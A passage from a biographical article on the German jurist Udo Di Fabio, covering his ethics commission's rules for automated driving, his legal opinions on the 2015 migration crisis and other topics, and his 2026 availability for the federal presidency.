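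The difficulty is that an engineer has to write one program for both cases. The commission defended programming that reduces casualties by arguing that nobody knows who the victims will be when the program is written. If the program lowers the risk for every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody although a few suffer side effects.

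The argument supports better brakes well, but is less convincing for a rule that spares the larger group. Such a rule does not spread risk equally, because a person who usually walks alone gains less from it than people who walk in groups, and may even be worse off. A program that only minimises casualties would also swerve towards the person on the pavement, which the ban on offsetting forbids. One could reconcile the two sentences of rule 9 by letting the car count only people already in danger. This seems the most sensible reading, but the commission did not write it into the rule, and the car would have to predict reliably who is in danger.

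The commission describes a case in which a car with a passenger on a mountain road must either drive over a cliff or hit children playing in its path. Under rule 9, if the children count as uninvolved, the car should not sacrifice them to save the passenger, because he takes part in creating the risk. But the commission also says that nobody has a duty to give up his own life in an emergency and that self-protection does not automatically come second. It does not say which principle prevails in this case.

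### Criticism and replies

Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, wrote in the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that hardly any concrete programming guidelines followed from the commission's rules, and gave rule 8 as an example. He thought many of the other rules repeated earlier abstract goals, and that other experts should have handled the last six, on matters such as data, handovers and self-learning systems. But he supported the commission's proposal for a federal office to investigate accidents with automated vehicles.

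Others were more positive about the report. Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center considered it a very good framework for a debate that was only beginning. Raúl Rojas, who led a centre for intelligent systems in Berlin, welcomed its position on liability because he thought an owner who rides along like an airline passenger should not have to pay for accidents.

Rule 8 itself answers part of Winner's complaint. If no general instruction gives the right result in every dilemma situation, a commission that wrote one would be claiming to know more than it does. This doesn't answer the part about the numbers, where the commission did allow a general instruction and failed to define its limits. Di Fabio's own defence was practical. He said the task had been to produce usable results in a fairly short time, which was easier for a defined subject like automated driving than for digital innovation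 as a whole.

The seats held by Daimler and Volkswagen raise a problem Di Fabio had studied in the 1990s, that of companies helping to set the standards for their own products. Both carmakers stood to gain from a finding that automated driving is ethically acceptable, and from a liability rule no stricter than the usual one. However, the commission shifted responsibility towards manufacturers, told them to keep improving cars already on the road, and let users decide what happens to their data. Di Fabio's argument that engineers are useful on such a body is sound, but it justifies hearing them more than giving them votes. The commission had already heard the technical director of the carmakers' association at its expert hearing.

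### From rules to statute

The report came too late for the first German law on automated driving, an amendment to the Road Traffic Act that came into force on 21 June 2017, one day after the report's presentation. The amendment lets drivers hand over control as long as they remain ready to take it back.

The government still reacted quickly. The cabinet adopted an action plan on 23 August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017), and the government sent it to parliament the next day (Bundesregierung, 2017). In the plan, the government promised a legal framework that would make three principles binding: vehicles must avoid accidents as far as possible, avoiding injury to people comes before avoiding damage to property, and nobody may classify people by personal features. It also promised that nobody would have to use automated vehicles.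 It did not propose a binding rule on the number of victims, and said only that research and discussion on dilemma situations would continue.

Parliament kept this promise in the 2021 act on autonomous driving, which permits driverless vehicles in approved operating areas under remote technical supervision. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers a human life, it may not weigh the lives further by personal characteristics. The statute does not specify whether two lives count for more than one, a question the commission also left roughly as open.

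These provisions remain the basis of German law on driverless vehicles. In its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Union adopted a similar ban on weighing lives by personal features. It also required that people outside the vehicle receive no less protection than those inside. This second requirement is clearer than anything the commission wrote about the passenger on the cliff.

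Liability has shifted less than rule 10 suggests. A person injured by a driverless car in Germany can still claim against the vehicle's keeper, who is liable without fault and must carry insurance. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker. The victim therefore avoids a dispute about software, but the maker pays nothing if nobody pursues it. A new EU directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product and should make claims against makers easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

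Di Fabio told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that the G7 and G20 transport ministers had taken up the commission's results at once, which he put down partly to the strength of the German car industry. He applied this to AI, arguing that countries that lead in a technology can set rules for it, while those without their own industry tend to write defensive ones. Europe's data protection law is at least a partial counterexample, since American companies have had to adapt to it although Europe has few large platforms.

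Di Fabio also went beyond the commission's published rules on data. Rule 15 lets owners and users decide, in principle, who receives their vehicle data. He suggested that a car should be approved for automated driving only if its driver can actually retrieve the data and take it elsewhere. He also mentioned an idea from the commission's discussions that carmakers might act as trustees for their customers and negotiate for them with the big platforms.

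### Later writing on AI

In 2020 Di Fabio published "Metamorphosen der Zurechnung" ("Metamorphoses of attribution") in the law journal *JuristenZeitung*. Attribution is how lawyers connect an event with someone who must answer for it. If a driver runs a red light, the law treats this as his act, and he pays the fine. If software does the same, there may be a manufacturer, an operator and several suppliers, none of whom decided to run that light. In the article's subtitle, Di Fabio asks whether the person is in danger of being lost as a legal subject. The European Parliament had raised a related question about machines in 2017, when it suggested examining whether the most advanced robots should have a legal status as "electronic persons".

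Two years later he contributed a chapter to *Made in California*, a volume on the political ideology of Silicon Valley that he edited with Julian Dörr and Olaf Kowalski. The chapter deals with artificial intelligence and networked value creation, and in its title he asks whether digital development undermines "our ethical and constitutional foundations". The University of Bonn's list, which runs to December 2025, contains no later title on AI.

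## Bonn professor, author of legal opinions and public figure, 2003–2026

Di Fabio moved from his chair in Munich to one in Bonn in 2003, while still a judge, and it became his main post when he left the court in December 2011. In 2017 he founded a research college there on the normative foundations of society, the *Forschungskolleg normative Gesellschaftsgrundlagen*. He has directed it since, according to the Friedrich-August-von-Hayek-Stiftung's *Introduction of the Curators*. A speaker's profile from the Beethovenfest, Bonn's music festival, now describes him as a senior professor. German universities give this title to professors who have reached retirement age but continue to teach or do research.

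Some of his most widely used academic work is in legal commentaries, which explain a statute or constitution article by article and which German judges and officials often consult first. The University of Bonn lists his contributions to one of the standard commentaries on the Basic Law, which cover general freedom of action (2001), the right to life and physical integrity (2004), personal liberty (2009) and freedom of religion and conscience (2020). In 2008 he also wrote on the two sections of the Genetic Engineering Act that set up an expert commission on biological safety, returning to the subject of his habilitation. Until 2021 he co-edited the *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, a leading public law journal.

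### What a legal opinion is worth

Outside the universities, Di Fabio is better known for his legal opinions. Governments, associations and companies commission such opinions from scholars, who answer a legal question in writing, often for a fee. The client usually decides whether to publish the opinion. Opinions are not binding, and German judges decide questions of law themselves, so in court they treat an opinion as a well-argued submission from one side.

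Clients tend to pick scholars whose published views suit them, and they have little reason to publish unfavorable opinions. Published opinions are therefore a skewed sample, even if every author writes in good faith. Opinions by former constitutional judges carry extra weight in politics because people read them as forecasts of what the court would decide. Reading them this way is risky because the court's judges decide jointly.

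### The migration opinion for Bavaria

In early September 2015 Angela Merkel's government admitted thousands of refugees stranded in Hungary. It introduced checks on the Austrian border on 13 September but continued to let asylum seekers in. Most of them entered through Bavaria. Its premier, Horst Seehofer, led the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of Merkel's Christian Democrats and a member of her coalition. Seehofer's state government asked Di Fabio whether the federal government owed the states effective control of the border under the Basic Law.

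He answered in *Migrationskrise als föderales Verfassungsproblem* ("The migration crisis as a federal constitutional problem"), dated 8 January 2016. It is about 125 pages long and begins with figures on migration to Bavaria. Police there recorded about 645,000 people entering from September to December 2015, and special transfers moved almost 400,000 on to other states. The number of unaccompanied minors arriving in Bavaria rose from about 575 in 2013 to an expected 15,000 in 2015.

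His argument starts from federal loyalty, an unwritten principle under which the federation and the states must consider each other's interests when they use their powers. The federation controls entry to the country, but the states bear most of the consequences. They must house asylum seekers, run the schools and prosecute illegal entry, which in 2015 meant opening hundreds of thousands of cases. Article 30 of the Basic Law protects the states in carrying out their own tasks. Di Fabio concluded that if the federation neglects a power on which the states directly depend, it must resume using it effectively. This duty applies as soon as the states are likely to become unable to function.

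Members of the Schengen area have no routine checks at their internal borders and rely on each other to guard the outer ones. Under the EU's Dublin rules, the country where an asylum seeker first enters the Union is usually responsible for the claim. Di Fabio accepted that Germany may leave border control to such a system, but argued that the federation remains responsible if the system fails. He based this on the Lisbon judgment, in his reading of which control over who enters belongs to the core of statehood that Germany cannot give up to the Union.

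He also asked who had been entitled to make the decision. Under the Asylum Act, border officers must refuse entry to people who come from safe countries, which include all of Germany's neighbours. A paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the federal parliament's research service, sets out two exceptions: cases where Germany is responsible for the claim under European or international law, and cases where the interior ministry orders officers to admit people on humanitarian, political or international law grounds. Di Fabio thought a ministerial order was too weak a basis for a lasting or unlimited departure from the statute, and that the government had to obtain a law without delay that limited the kind and extent of admissions. He doubted that even parliament could permit entry that was in practice uncontrolled.

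He rejected the idea that human dignity requires open borders. The Basic Law guarantees humane treatment to everyone on German territory but does not promise protection to everyone in the world. He thought such an unlimited duty would make democratic self-government impossible.

Di Fabio nevertheless concluded cautiously that the federation has political discretion over what it must do to repair the European system, and that courts can review its decisions only to a limited extent. At the time, he saw "some" signs that it was doing less than the minimum. In his view, the government could wait to see whether measures such as better protection of the outer borders worked. It had to secure the German border itself, at least temporarily, only if they failed.

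Bavarian politicians were less cautious. The CSU group in the state parliament warmly welcomed the opinion and called for limits on arrivals in its *12-Punkte-Plan zur Begrenzung der Flüchtlingszahlen!* (CSU-Landtagsfraktion, 2016). The Free Voters, then in opposition, cited the opinion in the motion *Grundgesetzverstoß beenden* (Aiwanger, Streibl and colleagues) and demanded that Bavaria sue at once. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported that Seehofer had announced he would first write to the federal government and go to the Federal Constitutional Court if the government did nothing.

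Seehofer's plan matched the procedural part of the opinion. A state has six months to bring a case against the federation, and Di Fabio calculated that the period would not end before March 2016. If Bavaria formally asked the federal government to act and it refused, the refusal would start a new period. He also thought Bavaria could sue a government to which its own ruling party belonged, partly because the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had a majority without the CSU and could outvote it.

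### Replies, and a lawsuit that never came

The Bundestag's research service responded within a week in *Kontrolle der Bundesgrenzen aus föderaler Perspektive* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2016), questioning whether the federation already had a concrete duty to act. This is a fair objection, because Di Fabio's conclusion leaves the government so much discretion that it is hard to say what a court could have ordered.

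The law professors Jürgen Bast and Christoph Möllers replied to the opinion in *Dem Freistaat zum Gefallen* (Verfassungsblog, 2016). The title, roughly "As a favour to the Free State", implies that Bavaria got the answer it wanted. Möllers and Daniel Halberstam had already attacked the Lisbon judgment in 2009. Bast specialises in migration law, and Di Fabio's bibliography includes two of Bast's works. The University of Bonn's list includes a journal version of the opinion but no article by Di Fabio answering Bast and Möllers.

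The most serious difficulties for the opinion come from EU law. The Dublin rules require a procedure to establish which country is responsible for an asylum seeker, so officers cannot turn people back to Austria on the basis of a German statute alone. In the Jafari case of July 2017, the European Court of Justice held that these rules had continued to apply during the crisis and confirmed that they allow any member state to take over a claim voluntarily. The continued force of the rules supports Di Fabio's complaint that other countries had failed to do their part, but the right to take over claims makes it difficult to call the German admissions illegal as such.

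The border between Austria and Germany was already open, with no routine checks for years, and the government decided not to close it. The common phrase "opening of the border", which Di Fabio also used, is therefore misleading.

However, EU law does not settle whether parliament must decide. Even if Germany may voluntarily take over hundreds of thousands of claims, a decision of that size arguably belongs in the Bundestag. This argument seems the strongest part of the opinion, and it follows the same principle as the Lisbon judgment's ruling on the German statute.

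The Bavarian government sent its letter in January 2016 but dropped its plan to sue in May, after the number of arrivals had fallen sharply. The far-right Alternative for Germany did sue in 2018, but the Second Senate dismissed the case as inadmissible that December without ruling on the border. People kept arguing about the opinion. When a member of the Bundestag asked in 2018 whether the government had violated its duties to the states, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2018) traced the debate back to Di Fabio. A year later, a Social Democrat in the Bavarian parliament asked how much he had been paid for the opinion. According to *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 5. Juni 2019* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2019), the state chancellery replied that the fee was in line with that for comparable work, given his qualifications.

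The legal question arose again in May 2025, when the new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, ordered the police to turn asylum seekers back at the border. Dobrindt had appointed Di Fabio to the ethics commission nine years earlier. Within weeks, Berlin's administrative court held in three urgent cases that officers could not turn asylum seekers back without a Dublin procedure.

### Family firms, civil servants and climate lawsuits

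His most regular client has been the Stiftung Familienunternehmen, a Munich foundation that represents the interests of family businesses. The University of Bonn lists four of his studies that the foundation published, on the monetary union (2013), inheritance tax (2015), wealth taxes (2022) and sustainability rules for companies (2025). He has also sat on one of the foundation's boards, so he did not write for it as a complete outsider.

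The 2022 study deals with a question that is still current because parties on the left want to bring back the wealth tax. Germany has not levied the tax since 1997, because the Federal Constitutional Court objected in 1995 that the tax authorities valued land far below other assets. The Basic Law still mentions both a wealth tax and one-off levies on wealth. Owners of family firms have a particular interest in the answer, since most of their wealth is tied up in the business and they may have to take money out of it to pay.

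Di Fabio has also worked for the employees' side. In 2025 he wrote an opinion for DBB NRW, the civil servants' federation in North Rhine-Westphalia. The Basic Law obliges the state to pay civil servants enough to support a family. To keep costs down, several states began to assume in their calculations that a civil servant's partner also has an income. Di Fabio examined whether North Rhine-Westphalia may do this.

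His 2023 book *Verfassung und Klimahaftung* ("The constitution and climate liability") appeared with a commercial publisher, and the University of Bonn's list names no client. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must protect future freedom by cutting emissions in time. Environmental groups then sued carmakers, arguing that companies have similar duties. To accept this argument, a civil court would have to apply fundamental rights in private law, as in disputes between users and internet platforms. The book's subtitle refers to the limits on judges who develop the law in this way. A good reason for such limits is that a company that meets every emission standard should be able to rely on those standards. But limits on new duties do not rule out liability under existing ones. In May 2025 a court in Hamm dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company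 RWE because the flood risk to his house was too small, but it accepted that large emitters can in principle be liable under ordinary property law.

In an October 2026 opinion, Di Fabio called the proposed "EU Inc." unlawful. Founders could register this new type of company under one set of rules for the whole Union. The choice of treaty article matters because the flexibility clause, which the Union used for earlier European company forms, requires unanimity and, since the Lisbon judgment, a prior German law.

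### Advisory posts

Di Fabio served on the scientific advisory board for the celebrations of the Reformation's 500th anniversary in 2017. He and the church historian Johannes Schilling edited a book on how Protestantism changed the world. In April 2020 Armin Laschet, premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, appointed him to a twelve-member expert council on the economic and social consequences of the pandemic.

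He wrote several newspaper articles on the pandemic that spring, from "At the limits of the constitution" in early April to "The return of fundamental rights" in early May. In a 2021 journal article, he asked whether the slogan "Listen to the science!" signals the rebirth of an "epistemic democracy", in which knowledge rather than votes gives people authority. In his habilitation thesis he had worried about the influence of outside experts on officials, and he was now one of those experts.

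He has been a trustee of the Friedrich-August-von-Hayek-Stiftung, a foundation named after the free-market economist, since 2018. From 2020 to 2024 he sat on the ethics committee of the German branch of the law firm Freshfields. He has also served on boards of Deutsche Telekom's and Vodafone's German foundations and on the council of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a think tank that advises the government and the Bundestag.

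### Two books for general readers

In *Die Kultur der Freiheit* ("The culture of freedom", 2005), Di Fabio argues that Western societies live off family, religion and a sense of belonging that earlier generations built up, and that people who understand freedom only as release from such ties use up what makes a free society possible. He wants them to see marriage, children and commitment to a community as ways of using their freedom. He had made a legal version of the argument in a 2003 article that described the protection of marriage and the family as the Basic Law's decision for a "vital society".

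The book came out when Germans were worried about low birth rates, but its cultural explanation for them is weak. In 2005, German women had about 1.3 children on average and French women about 1.9, although France was hardly more religious or traditional. France had much better public childcare, which suggests that many Germans lacked practical support more than the right values. A state that promotes one way of life too strongly also raises a constitutional problem, because it restricts people who have chosen another.

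*Verfeindlichung* (roughly, "Turning into enemies") is dated 2025 in Di Fabio's own list and 2026 by the Beethovenfest, which gives the subtitle as "Democracies at the end of the friendly age". He thinks democracies weaken themselves when political camps treat each other as enemies. They have also faced real enemies abroad since Russia's attack on Ukraine. In his view, Germany and the EU will remain minor players in world politics unless they turn their economic strength into political and military power.

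The two halves of this thesis are in tension. The Basic Law allows the state to ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order, so citizens need some way to tell an opponent from an enemy at home too. A general plea for less hostility does not provide one. A European force would be the obvious way to pool military power, but the Lisbon judgment restricts this and Di Fabio rejects a United States of Europe. He therefore has to rely on national governments to agree, which they have often found difficult.

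### The federal presidency

In September 2026 Di Fabio said he was available to serve as federal president, according to *Udo Di Fabio offen für Amt des Bundespräsidenten* (2026). He described serving, if asked, as a constitutional lawyer's duty. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, whose second term ends in March 2027, cannot stand again.

The president's role is mainly ceremonial, but a few of its powers would suit a constitutional lawyer. The president signs federal laws and can refuse if a law clearly violates the Basic Law. The president may also decide whether to dissolve the Bundestag after a chancellor loses a vote of confidence, which was the subject of one of Di Fabio's cases in 2005. There is also a precedent in Roman Herzog, who was president of the Federal Constitutional Court before serving as federal president from 1994 to 1999.

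His chances were probably never good. The Federal Convention, made up of Bundestag members and an equal number of state delegates, elects the president, and the parties usually settle on a candidate beforehand. All twelve presidents have been men, and the Social Democrats and Greens had been campaigning for a woman since at least February, as DW's *Will Germany elect a woman as head of state?* (2026) reported. The CSU wanted Ilse Aigner, the president of the Bavarian parliament. In late October the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, still insisted that it was up to his own Christian Democrats to propose a candidate, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Merz legt sich nicht fest* (2026).

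On 10 November Merz presented Aigner as the candidate after the Christian Democrats' leadership nominated her. *Ilse Aigner nominated for Federal President* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa on deutschland.de, describes her as widely expected to win on 30 January 2027. She would be the first woman in the office and the first president from the CSU.
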